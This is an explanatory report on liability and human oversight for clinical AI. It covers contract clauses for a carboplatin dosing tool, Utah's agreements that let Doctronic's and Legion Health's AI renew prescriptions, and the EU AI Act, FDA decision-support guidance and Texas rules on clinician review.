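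An indemnity is one party's promise to cover the other's losses, often including legal costs. OpenEvidence requires users to indemnify the company against claims that result from their use of the service. Even a doctor who used the tool carefully could therefore have to pay the company's legal costs if her patient sued it. Abridge's indemnity is narrower and covers third-party claims that arise from a clinician's breach of Abridge's terms.

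Vendors also shift risk to one another. Epic's *Terms of Use* for companies that connect software to its record system make those companies responsible for claims of patient harm related to their products and require them to indemnify Epic. A start-up that sells a dosing tool through Epic's system takes on that risk before it negotiates with a hospital, so it has a reason to pass some of the risk on to the hospital.

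Mello and Guha suggest dividing indemnities by cause, so that the developer pays for errors in the model's output and the hospital pays for poor deployment or misuse. Morgan Lewis lists more causes to allocate, including design defects, faulty connections to the health record, poor data from the hospital and the vendor's failure to deliver a warning or update. The longer list helps with the carboplatin error, because the wrong output could have come from the model choosing the old test or from the hospital's laboratory feed never supplying the new one.

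A liability cap can make a generous indemnity nearly worthless. OpenEvidence caps its total liability at $100, and Abridge's clinician terms set a $1,000 cap. Hospitals can negotiate higher limits, but these may still cover only a small part of a loss. Suppose a hospital pays $150,000 a year for the dosing tool, and the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees. A defect injures a patient, and the hospital pays her $1 million. If the cap applies to the indemnity, the hospital can recover $150,000 and bears the other $850,000, even if the vendor admits full fault. Morgan Lewis therefore advises parties to consider excluding patient-safety events, among other things, from the cap.

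The vendor must also be able to pay. Mello and Guha recommend minimum insurance requirements, and Morgan Lewis lists cover for technology errors, cyber incidents and malpractice claims. Clinicians also need to check their own insurance. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) reports that some malpractice insurers limit cover for practices that rely heavily on AI to uses approved by the Food and Drug Administration, although The Doctors Company, a large insurer, had no AI exclusion at the time. A doctor who has agreed on screen to indemnify a vendor should also ask whether her policy covers debts she owes only because of a contract.

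In early 2024, Mello and Guha thought hospitals could win better terms because developers were competing for health systems' business and data. That probably still holds for a hospital comparing several dosing start-ups, but a hospital has less leverage when the AI feature arrives in an update to the record system it already depends on. Even a large health system can fail to reach terms. MaineHealth's *Do NOT enter PHI or other sensitive data into OpenEvidence* warns staff that MaineHealth and OpenEvidence have not agreed a contract on handling patient data, and that the agreements individual users accept do not cover MaineHealth's data.

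### Model changes, logs and suspension

Payment clauses apply mostly after an injury, but others, such as those requiring notice of changes to the model, can help staff prevent one. The committee that approved the tool can review an update only if it knows about the change. OpenEvidence reserves the right to modify or discontinue its services without prior notice. Liu and Liu want contracts to require notice of material changes that affect performance or authorised use, and to give hospitals the right to return to an earlier version where feasible. A hospital should probably accept urgent security fixes without a waiting period, provided the vendor reports them promptly.

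To reconstruct the 575 mg draft, the hospital would need access to logs showing the model version, the GFR, the date of the blood test, the time the draft appeared and the name of the person who signed it. PYMNTS's *Hospitals Can't Outsource AI Accountability* points out that a hospital cannot investigate an adverse event if the vendor controls the relevant records, and calls for duties to log and preserve them. The retention period also matters. If the vendor deletes logs after 90 days and the patient's lawyer writes after a year, the hospital may have a signed order for 575 mg but no way to show what the oncologist saw. Liu and Liu would add access to validation evidence and audits by independent reviewers, without necessarily requiring the vendor to disclose all its source code.

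Both the vendor and the hospital may want the right to suspend a tool. Abridge can cut off access when it considers this reasonably necessary to prevent a data breach or legal liability. A sudden suspension would force the hospital onto its fallback worksheet, so the hospital should ask for notice where the danger allows. Liu and Liu want hospitals to have contractual rights and practical means to pause, restrict or disable a tool. Without them, the pharmacist given authority in the internal register may only be able to call the vendor.

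It is hard to tell how many hospitals have obtained such terms. Bloomberg Law's *AI’s Risks Fly Under Contract Drafters’ Radar* (2026) searched more than 670 publicly filed technology agreements signed since the beginning of 2023 and rarely found terms specific to AI. Hospitals file few of their agreements publicly, so the search is only a rough guide to hospital contracts. The law firm Epstein Becker Green's *Health Care AI Vendor Agreements Checklist* covers health care specifically and judges that few agreements contain proper monitoring requirements, but it gives no count.

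Physicians may be paying more attention to a contract's data terms than to how it assigns responsibility. *Legal and Ethical Challenges in Integrating AI Into Clinical Practice* studied the advice that physicians sought about AI. Their most common questions about vendor contracts were who owns the data, where it is stored, how long the vendor keeps it and who else can see it. A contract could answer all of these questions and still leave the oncologist responsible for a blood test she can't see.

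### Two clauses for the carboplatin draft

A weak clause for the dosing tool might read like this:

> The tool supports clinical decisions and does not replace them. The treating clinician is solely responsible for every dose and for checking the tool's output. The vendor does not promise that the output is accurate and is not liable for any clinical decision.

This arrangement requires the vendor to do almost nothing beyond supplying the software. The oncologist must check the output but has no right to know which blood test it came from. The vendor does not have to help the hospital pay for an injury.

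A stronger clause is longer because it has to give the oncologist something to decide with. The time limits and the sum of money are invented:

> The tool drafts carboplatin doses for adults. Every draft shows the GFR and the date of the blood test, and the tool produces no draft from a test more than seven days old. The responsible oncologist decides the dose and may change or reject any draft. The vendor gives 30 days' notice before changing how the tool uses laboratory results, except for urgent safety or security fixes, which it reports within one day. The vendor keeps a record of every draft for ten years and supplies it within five days of a request. The hospital may switch the tool off at any time without penalty. The hospital gives the oncologist access to current results, keeps its laboratory feed working and reports suspected errors within two days. The vendor pays for harm from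 the tool's design, its updates or a missing warning. The hospital pays for harm from its laboratory feed, its settings or its staff's decisions. If both contributed, an independent reviewer divides the cost. The vendor's liability for injuries to patients is limited to $10 million a year, and it carries insurance for that amount.

Suppose the tool uses a three-week-old result and doesn't show the date. Under the weak clause, the hospital pays because the oncologist signed. Under the strong clause, the vendor has broken two promises and pays for its share of the harm, even though she signed. If the hospital's feed had put today's date on the old result, the hospital would pay under either clause.

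The case is harder when a draft correctly shows a six-day-old test result but the record holds a newer one. The oncologist could have checked the record, and the hospital's feed should have sent the new result to the tool. The hospital would probably pay for both failures. But showing the test date on the screen gives the oncologist a chance to notice the problem before the drip starts, which matters more to the patient than who pays afterwards.

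*Ethical and legal challenges of integrating artificial intelligence into paediatric surgery* proposes another model, in which the clinician has day-to-day responsibility, the vendor takes over responsibility when someone demonstrates a defect in the design or an update, and a no-fault fund covers the remaining cases. The fund is attractive for injuries that nobody can trace to a particular mistake, though someone would have to pay into it. The clinician would remain responsible until someone demonstrated a defect, so she would depend heavily on the vendor's logs.

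The vendor may charge more for the strong clause or refuse to sign it, and a small hospital may have no other supplier. The clause also can't give the oncologist more time. The hospital would have to do that by scheduling fewer patients or hiring more staff.

### What a contract cannot settle

A patient's right to sue does not depend on how a hospital and its AI vendor divide costs in their contract, because the patient is not a party to it. In April 2026, patients filed a federal lawsuit against two California health systems, Sutter Health and MemorialCare, over AI tools that allegedly recorded their visits without consent, according to EisnerAmper (2026). An indemnity might let a hospital recover some of its costs from the vendor later, but it would not prevent patients from suing the hospital.

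A contract can still affect the patient indirectly. In *Sampson*, the court used the licence to define the vendor's duties. The Harvard law professor Glenn Cohen has also warned that the parties may blame one another or have agreements that reallocate liability (The Guardian, quoted in Patient Safety Learning, 2025). The patient may not be able to see those agreements when choosing whom to sue. A vendor can also face claims over its own promises to patients. The Alabama court revived the fraud claim against HeartWise, despite the clause on final authority, because there was substantial evidence that Sampson had relied on its claims about the programme.

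*Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, a review of legal and ethical questions, concludes that contractual allocation "cannot erase duties imposed by law or professional ethics". If a state allows only licensed practitioners to prescribe chemotherapy, a contract clause that lets the software sign an order for 575 mg does not make the order lawful. The state would have to relax its rule, as Utah has done in an agreement on prescription renewals.

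The clinician assigned the decision has often not signed the hospital's contract with the vendor either. Veradigm's *Client Master Agreement* for its record software makes the client organisation responsible for each authorised user's compliance. The oncologist could be an authorised user without ever having seen the agreement. Her obligations to the hospital come from her employment terms, her privileges and its policies, so she may never learn of a condition in the vendor contract, such as a requirement to check every laboratory value by hand.

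Clinicians sometimes accept a vendor's terms individually. In *Clinical AI liability lands on you, not the vendor*, Silvertooth (2026), a physician, describes clicking "I agree" on an update to a tool she uses at work. Under Abridge's 2022 terms, a clinician remains bound by the individual terms even when her hospital has a master agreement. A hospital could therefore negotiate a $10 million liability limit while its oncologist has accepted one of $1,000. The master agreement should replace any terms that staff accept on screen, and the hospital should tell them what it has agreed to on their behalf.

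## Agreements that let the AI decide

Utah has relaxed, for the start-up Doctronic, its rule on who may authorise a prescription. Doctronic's AI system questions patients online about their health. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets the system renew prescriptions that a licensed clinician has already written. Although the title calls it a draft, the parties signed the agreement on 23 and 24 October 2025, and the state announced it the following January. At first a physician approves every renewal. If the pilot reaches its later phases, the system will become autonomous clinical AI, meaning that its output takes effect without a clinician approving each case.

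### The rules Utah set aside

The Utah Code allows "regulatory mitigation agreements", which permit a company to use AI despite a law or rule that might impede it. The Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the agency that regulates the field must both sign. For prescriptions, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing.

Under Schedule A of the agreement, Doctronic's AI may authorise renewals for Utah residents for 12 months, and the Division will not treat this as unlicensed practice. The Division also agrees not to enforce some telehealth rules. For example, the AI doesn't have to create a medical record and make it available to the patient, as a human telehealth provider would.

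The Division also promises not to discipline the clinician named on the prescription for relying on the AI if she serves only as the named prescriber and has no direct contact with the patient or another provider. Yet the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy tells the public in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that there is "an accountable practitioner behind every order" and that the licensing standards for such professionals are "untouched". The second assurance is hard to reconcile with Schedule A. A patient could still sue the physician, but the agency that polices her licence has agreed not to act on this ground.

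The Office also explains that a physician can approve renewals through a protocol she sets for the AI. The protocol resembles a hospital's standing order, but its criteria are harder to check because Doctronic's decisions depend on how generative AI interprets a patient's answers.

### What the AI may renew, and when it must stop

The agreement covers 192 drugs, including statins, blood pressure pills, antidepressants and contraceptives, along with a few over-the-counter products such as melatonin. It excludes controlled substances. Becker's Hospital Review reported in *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* that it also excludes pain management drugs, but the list contains ibuprofen, naproxen and several other ordinary painkillers. The state has since removed flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills.

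Suppose a patient is about to run out of metformin, which she takes for diabetes. She creates an account, proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle. The software matches the name on the label to hers, reads the drug and dose, and checks both against Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records. It asks why she takes the drug, whether it is working, and whether she has had side effects, new illnesses, allergies or recent blood tests. It checks her other medicines for interactions. If everything fits the guidelines, it can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new drug or change a dose.

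The system must pass the case to a Utah-licensed physician if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, if the patient's answers conflict, or if she may have a complication from the drug. She can ask for a physician at any point, and so can the pharmacist, who sees that an AI system produced the renewal. The system must also escalate cases whose complexity exceeds "predetermined safety thresholds", but the agreement doesn't define those thresholds. If the software can't identify a patient, she gets an email address for technical support instead of a physician.

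The kidneys clear metformin, so this patient faces a milder version of the carboplatin problem. Surescripts shows what pharmacies have dispensed to her but not her latest kidney test, and she may not know the result. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledged in its *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) that such gaps matter most in chronic disease, the area the pilot covers.

The Office nevertheless advised against requiring access to the patient's health record, arguing mainly that many renewals approved by people are based on equally little information. Covering doctors often approve a queue of requests without much individual review, and Utah pharmacists may dispense an emergency refill using only the pharmacy's own file. By one estimate, 22.1% of adults in the state also have no primary care provider who would hold a record. The Office recommended that Doctronic ask patients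 to share their records or accept a free telehealth appointment, and note the reason if they decline both.

The comparison with existing practice is fair, but it only partly supports AI renewals. The Office conceded that a local pharmacist may remember the patient and can talk to her in person.

### 250 patients, or 250 for each group of drugs

Schedule B divides the pilot into three phases. In the first, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. This approval gate fits the "doctor, not device" principle that the sponsor of Utah's law invoked in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*. In the second phase, the AI sends renewals directly and physicians review all of them afterwards. In the third, physicians review a monthly sample of 5–10% of renewals, analyse the escalated cases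 every quarter and assess the whole system once a year.

Under Schedule B of the signed agreement, the first phase covers the first 250 patients in all, and the second covers the next 1,000. Becker's instead described a first-phase threshold of 250 prescriptions in each medication class. After the agreement was signed, the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy changed the rule so that each medication group advances separately, once it has reached 250 prescriptions and the Office has approved the move.

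The change closes a serious gap in the original rule. Most of the first 250 patients could have been taking statins and blood pressure pills, so the AI could have begun renewing blood thinners on its own after physicians had checked only a few blood thinner renewals. If the groups match the nine classes in the agreement's drug list, physicians will now have to approve at least 2,250 prescriptions before every group has advanced.

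Reviewing 250 renewals can't rule out a rare but dangerous error. If physicians found no such error in those renewals, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, by a common statistical rule of thumb that divides three by the number of cases. Sampling is even less reliable for catching individual mistakes. If the AI handled 2,000 renewals a month in the third phase and two were dangerous, a 5% sample would have only about a 10% chance of including at least one of them. Doctronic also plans to have a language model check every conversation, but that model could be prone to the same errors as the first.

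Schedule B names the measures for each phase, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no minimum score for any of them. The Office, whose approval is the main safeguard, could therefore let the AI advance with an agreement rate of 99% or 85%.

### Reports, termination and remedies

Doctronic must send the Office a monthly report on how many requests the AI accepted and denied, how many of each a physician reviewed, and how often the physician agreed. The company must also pass on its physicians' observations, a random sample of cases without patients' names, and information about complaints. It must report any harm it learns a renewal has caused, but a patient hospitalized with internal bleeding may not think to tell the company that renewed her blood thinner.

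Doctronic must indemnify the state's Office and Division against claims and losses that arise from its work under the agreement. The company makes no similar promise to the pharmacists who dispense the drugs or to the physicians whose names appear on the prescriptions.

Either the Office or Doctronic may end the agreement at any time and for any reason. The Division signed it but does not have that right, and neither do the state's licensing boards. If the agreement ends, the ordinary rules apply to Doctronic again.

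The agreement limits only what the Division may do, so patients keep every legal remedy they had before, including the right to sue if they are injured. But it doesn't settle whether a court should treat a bad renewal as malpractice, a defective product or the named physician's mistake. Michelle Mello, the Stanford scholar who studied vendor contracts with Guha, called the agreement murky on Doctronic's accountability, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. She now sits on the state's advisory group for AI in health care.

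### The medical board asks the state to stop

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned about the agreement only after the system went live. On 20 April, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They argued that every renewal requires a clinical reassessment and that patients who refill drugs without one can spend years on outdated treatment.

The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials argued that the pilot was already safe because a physician reviewed every decision in the first phase. That is a good reason not to halt the first phase, but it does little to answer the board's objection to later phases, in which the AI would renew prescriptions without that review. Officials also reminded the board that its role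 was advisory. The board has since set up a working group that meets regularly with the Office to discuss proposals.

After about three months, the pilot was still in its first phase, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's public status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the risk from its disagreements with physicians from none to minor-to-moderate. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses, which the Office thought unlikely to harm ordinary users. The Office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

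TechTarget reported the five-month results, which are more informative. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, before approving the rest. They considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

Out of every 100 requests, the AI would have renewed six or seven that the reviewing physician wanted to know more about first. It also sent about nine to a physician unnecessarily. The unchecked renewals matter more because they could harm a patient, while an unnecessary escalation only takes some of a physician's time. Many of those renewals may have been harmless, though. Utah state officials reported in *Healthcare AI*, slides for the medical board, that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other.

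In October 2026 physicians still had to approve each renewal, according to the Hungarian news site Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026). The agreement's original 12-month term ended that month, so it had produced little or no evidence about AI that renews prescriptions alone. Origo also cautioned that the published results came from a limited number of cases and from physicians who take part in the programme. The Office says it must decide whether to continue the agreement, and its FAQ does not record a decision.

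### What the 99.2% figure measured

Doctronic's application to the state cited a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits in which its AI's treatment plans matched those of board-certified clinicians in 99.2% of cases. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases. When the two differed, expert reviewers judged the AI's performance better 36.1% of the time. Both of Doctronic's co-founders, Matt Pavelle and Adam Oskowitz, co-wrote the study.

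The two percentages show how loosely two treatment plans can "match". In 500 visits, a 99.2% match rate means that only four plans did not match, while an 81% rate means that the leading diagnoses differed in 95 visits. So in at least 91 visits, the plans counted as matching even though the leading diagnoses differed. That can be reasonable, because a doctor might give the same advice for a cold and for mild sinusitis, but it makes 99.2% a poor guide to how well the AI detects small differences between patients.

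Urgent care is also a different task from renewing a prescription. A patient with a new cough describes a problem, while a patient who wants more blood pressure pills may feel fine and have a kidney problem that only a blood test would reveal. The pilot's lower figure, 91%, deserves more weight because it comes from actual renewal requests. Neither figure measures whether patients did better or worse. Becker's reported Oskowitz's claim that the AI is "infinitely safer than a human doctor," but both figures fall far short of supporting it.

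### Legion Health and the newer pilots

Utah's second agreement is with Legion Health, a virtual psychiatric clinic. Legion's AI may renew antidepressants and other non-controlled psychiatric drugs for stable patients, but not benzodiazepines or antipsychotics. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires the AI to pass a case to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects. Like Doctronic's agreement, Legion's preserves injured patients' legal remedies.

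The Legion agreement is stricter about when the AI may advance. Reviewing clinicians must agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Doctronic's 91% would fall short if Legion counts a request for more information as a disagreement, but a second physician's rate of agreement might fall short too. If psychiatrists reviewing these requests agree with one another only 91% of the time, 98% is an unrealistic target, and Legion could reach it only by choosing very easy cases or very agreeable reviewers.

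According to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*, urgent cases should reach a clinician's queue within 24 business hours, which could mean three working days if a business day has eight hours. That deadline should be shorter because a patient who has just told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts needs a person much sooner.

As of 2 December 2026, Legion had not started its pilot but planned to launch by the end of the year (Constantin, 2026, *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah*).

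Utah has also moved beyond renewals. *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (Holland & Knight, 2026) describes three more pilots that the state announced on 5 October. August AI will renew prescriptions, Expect Fitness will plan pelvic floor physiotherapy, and Nolla Health will treat acne, including with drugs the patient has never taken. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the state also brought in outside evaluators.

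| | Doctronic, as signed | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI may do | Renew 192 common drugs | Renew non-controlled psychiatric drugs | Diagnose acne and prescribe treatments for the skin |
| Review before the pharmacy receives the prescription | One physician, for the first 250 patients | One clinician, for the first 250 requests | Two physicians, for every prescription in the first stage |
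| Agreement needed to advance | No figure | Above 98% | At least 95%, with no missed hard stops |
| Review afterwards | The next 1,000 patients, then 5–10% a month | The next 1,000 requests, then a monthly sample | Weekly reviews, then at least 10% a month |

A hard stop here is a condition that must block the prescription, such as pregnancy. Nolla's rule on hard stops covers errors that an agreement rate can miss. An AI system could agree with physicians 99% of the time and still prescribe an unsuitable drug to the one pregnant patient in a hundred. Counting missed hard stops separately makes that error visible even when the system gets the easy cases right.

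### Malpractice insurance and the eye-screening precedent

While Utah was promising that patients would keep their remedies, Doctronic tried to limit those remedies in its public terms of service. The company stated there that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and that its services did not create a doctor–patient relationship. It also capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Doctronic charged $4 per renewal, so the cap would be $200 for a patient who renewed one drug every month and paid $24 over six months.

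Such clauses are common in hospitals' contracts with vendors, but here the vendor's software was taking over part of the prescriber's job. In its May memorandum, the Office argued that Doctronic was in effect exercising the clinical judgement that exposes doctors to malpractice claims. It asked the company to delete the malpractice clause and to stop applying the cap to renewals in the pilot. The Office now prohibits participants from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm.

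A right to sue is worth little if the company can't pay. Ordinary malpractice insurance covers licensed professionals, so an insurer might dispute a claim over a renewal that no professional reviewed. Becker's reported in January that Doctronic had bought malpractice insurance that holds its AI to the same standard of accountability as a physician. The signed agreement did not require this, but the Office now expects every participant either to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI-initiated clinical risks or to self-insure. A company that self-insures pays claims from its own funds, which is poor protection for patients if it is a start-up that may run out of money.

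Diabetic eye screening offers an older and clearer model. In 2018 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, which looks for retinal damage that can lead to blindness. Clinic staff photograph the patient's eyes. The software then either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises rescreening in 12 months, and no specialist has to interpret the photographs first. The developer, Digital Diagnostics, accepts liability for the software's output and carries malpractice insurance. Since 2019, American Medical Association (AMA) policy has said that developers of autonomous systems should do both.

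Digital Diagnostics had a good idea of the risk it was accepting. Michael Abràmoff, the company's founder, and colleagues published a trial in 2018 of 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Compared with expert readings of detailed retinal images, the software detected about 87% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 91% of those without it. An insurer can use error rates like these to estimate risk.

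Prescription renewals are harder to insure on the same basis because the renewal system handles about 190 drugs instead of one eye disease, relies partly on what patients remember, and has no reference standard except other physicians' opinions. The eye-screening developer's promise covers a wrong result, but the clinic still has to make sure that a patient with a referral sees a specialist.

The FDA reviewed the eye-screening trial before clinics could use the software, while Doctronic's permission came from a state agreement that can't waive federal law. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

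### Should a clinician stay involved?

Utah treats physician review as a precaution that can become unnecessary as the AI improves. An August 2026 viewpoint in *JAMA* went further, arguing that AI alone will outperform doctors working with AI. If that is right, keeping physicians in the process will eventually harm patients, because they will sometimes overrule correct recommendations. Parsons and Rodman took the opposing side in *Annals of Internal Medicine*.

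The AMA has also resisted removing physicians. Its chief executive, John Whyte, warned that AI poses serious risks "without physician input", according to Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*. But the AMA's October 2026 governance framework allows AI to gain clinical authority through evidence.

Utah's data can't be used to settle this dispute because they measure how often the AI and physicians agree. When the AI recommends a renewal and the physician asks for a blood test first, the state records a disagreement, but whether the physician was right depends on what the test would have shown. An AI system that was better than physicians would also disagree with them sometimes, so a 99% agreement threshold could keep it from advancing, just as it could a worse system. A proper test would randomly assign requests to AI alone, physicians alone, or physicians with AI, and compare side effects,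 hospital admissions and missed doses. Schedule B does not include such a comparison.

The pilot also tests a limited form of human involvement, in which the physician judges a renewal from information the AI has gathered. She can easily miss whatever the AI failed to ask about. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, told Straight Arrow News that patients who come in for a renewal may mention a headache or a rash, and that a clinician then works out whether the drug caused it. A physician who only reads the AI's notes may never get that chance. Even if the pilot found no benefit from her review, a doctor who talks to the patient might still help a good deal.

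Brent Kious, a psychiatrist at the same university, worries that patients may overlook side effects or adjust their answers to get the drug, according to Fox News' *AI chatbots refilling psych meds sparks debate*. Patients can mislead doctors too, but a psychiatrist who has known someone for years has a better chance of noticing.

The best argument for AI-only renewals is that some patients would otherwise go without their medicine. The Office's memorandum cites an estimate that links about 125,000 American deaths a year to patients not taking drugs as prescribed. Easier renewals could prevent only some of these deaths, since people also stop taking drugs because of cost or side effects. Kious doubts that renewals would improve access much, at least through Legion's service, because patients must already be stable and under care to qualify.

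The answer probably differs by drug. If a stable patient is about to run out of a statin and can't get an appointment for six weeks, an AI renewal is probably better than a gap in treatment. If a patient takes a blood thinner and has no recent kidney test, a mistaken renewal could cause a serious bleed. The Office's memorandum proposed requiring current laboratory results and regular physician visits for blood thinners such as apixaban. Because each medication group now advances separately, Utah could let the AI renew statins on its own and still require a physician's approval for blood thinners.

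## Laws that require a human decision-maker

Utah had to exempt Doctronic from its ordinary law, which allows only licensed people to prescribe. Licensing laws like this mostly predate clinical AI and give little guidance on how much of the work a licensed person may leave to software before signing. Newer laws and guidance address human involvement more directly, but they differ on which decision they cover, who must make it, what that person has to do, and whether software must enforce the rule.

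Some of these laws concern care decisions, such as whether a patient gets 375 mg of carboplatin. Others concern coverage decisions, which determine whether an insurer will pay. If an insurer refuses to pay for a scan, the oncologist may still order it, but many patients could not afford it. The laws on coverage decisions are the most explicit about who must decide, even though these decisions affect care less directly.

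### Europe requires someone who can stop the system

The EU AI Act's main oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if an outside body must assess the device before sale. The carboplatin tool would probably count as high-risk, because European device law generally requires outside assessment of software that informs treatment.

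The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design systems that people can oversee effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output in any particular case, and halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar. Developers must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, though awareness alone may not help much when an oncologist has forty drafts to sign.

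Article 14 lets the developer build oversight measures into the software, specify measures for the hospital to carry out, or do both, in proportion to the risk. It does not require the dosing tool to hold a draft until the oncologist approves it. An instruction that "a qualified clinician must check each dose" could therefore be part of a lawful design, even if the software does not confirm that the check took place.

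The Act is much stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control. Under American chemotherapy standards, two clinicians should check an infusion in a similar way, but the AI Act has no such rule for drug doses.

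The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a hospital, as the deployer, to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The hospital remains free to organise its own staff, so the overseer need not be the person who decides the patient's dose. The article doesn't specify how much time counts as "necessary support".

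IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that organisations often assume that an organisational chart proves they have assigned oversight. A chart shows who reports to whom, but not whether the lead pharmacist knows how the tool chooses a blood test or whether anyone covers for her at night.

Article 26 requires more of a hospital that has reason to think the tool may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions. The hospital must then suspend the tool and promptly inform the supplier and the authorities. Eleven corrected doses in a month could be reason enough. The hospital must also keep, for at least six months, any of the tool's automatic logs that are under its control. Access to logs that the supplier holds still depends on the contract.

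### The European start dates have moved

These duties do not bind hospitals yet. In July 2026, the European Union adopted an amending law that postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For AI in medical devices, the duties now apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. For high-risk systems that the Act lists by use, such as those that sort emergency patients by urgency, they apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Article 26 requires deployers to tell people when a listed system helps to make decisions about them, but it does not require them to tell a patient whose dose comes from a medical device.

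Developers and deployers already have a weaker duty to support "AI literacy" among their staff, although under the amended text they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

Many older tools may be exempt from the main duties for years. A developer that lawfully sells the first copy of a dosing tool in July 2028 may keep selling the same model to other hospitals, and the new requirements apply only after a significant change to the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. That deadline could apply to tools for public hospitals, depending on whether the hospital counts as a public authority. A private clinic could use an unchanged tool for much longer.

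The European Commission could also narrow these duties before they take effect. By 2 August 2027, it must specify which requirements it will limit for products that other EU law already regulates to an equivalent standard. The provisions it may limit include Article 14 but not Article 26.

A separate reform of medical device law would go further by moving medical devices to a different part of the AI Act's product list. Team-NB's *Artificial intelligence council parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules*, from an association of the bodies that assess devices, confirms that the July amendments left devices directly under the Act. After the move, the high-risk requirements would apply to devices only if the Commission explicitly extended them, as Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* explains. For products on that part of the list, the Act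 removes both the hospital's duties in Article 26 and the developer's in Article 14.

This helps to explain why the European Parliament's health committee wanted health institutions to have rules on documentation and human oversight of high-risk devices. The committee made the request on 3 December 2026, even as it backed removing overlapping AI requirements for medical devices, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing bodies, warned that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. It also has a commercial interest, since its members would probably do some of the testing. The committee's position is not law, and a hospital planning for 2028 can't yet be sure which oversight rules it will face.

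### The FDA asks whether a clinician could check

American federal law does not generally require a clinician to make the decision when AI recommends treatment, but it exempts some software from regulation as a medical device if a clinician can check the software's reasoning.

Congress set four conditions for this exemption in 2016, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets them. The current version, dated 29 January, replaced one issued on 6 January. To qualify, software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work from medical information, such as laboratory results and guidelines. It must support a health professional's decision without replacing or directing her judgement. It must also let her independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

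The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling describe the required inputs, how the algorithm works, what data the developer used and how the software performed in validation studies. The output should also flag missing, corrupted or unexpected patient data. A dosing tool that did not show the date of the blood test it relied on would have a weak case for the exemption.

The carboplatin draft might also fail the third condition. Software fails it by giving a specific treatment output or directive, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. With a GFR of 50, the formula gives 375 mg for a target exposure of 5, 450 mg for 6 and 525 mg for 7. A developer could show all three doses and let the oncologist choose. If the tool showed only 375 mg, the developer would have to argue that no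 other dose was clinically appropriate under the patient's protocol.

Urgent decisions fall outside the exemption because the clinician is unlikely to have time to check the recommendation. The FDA adds that urgency makes automation bias worse. In the FDA's examples, software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease may escape enforcement, while software that predicts a cardiovascular event within 24 hours remains a regulated device. But Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency still hasn't defined "time-critical".

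The review condition requires only that the software make review possible, so a tool can meet it even if an oncologist never opens the explanation. A tool that fails the test doesn't need a human decision-maker either, because it becomes a device that the FDA can authorise to work without a clinician reviewing each result, as it did with the diabetic eye-screening software. The four conditions are law, but the advice on meeting them is not binding, so developers may use other methods. The review condition is still useful because it gives developers a commercial reason to show clinicians where a recommendation came from.

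### Texas and Illinois regulate the professional

Texas Senate Bill 1188, in force since September 2025, allows practitioners to use AI to recommend a diagnosis or treatment from a patient's record if they act within their licence and no other law forbids that use. Practitioners must review all records created with AI, following the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records, and tell patients that they use AI.

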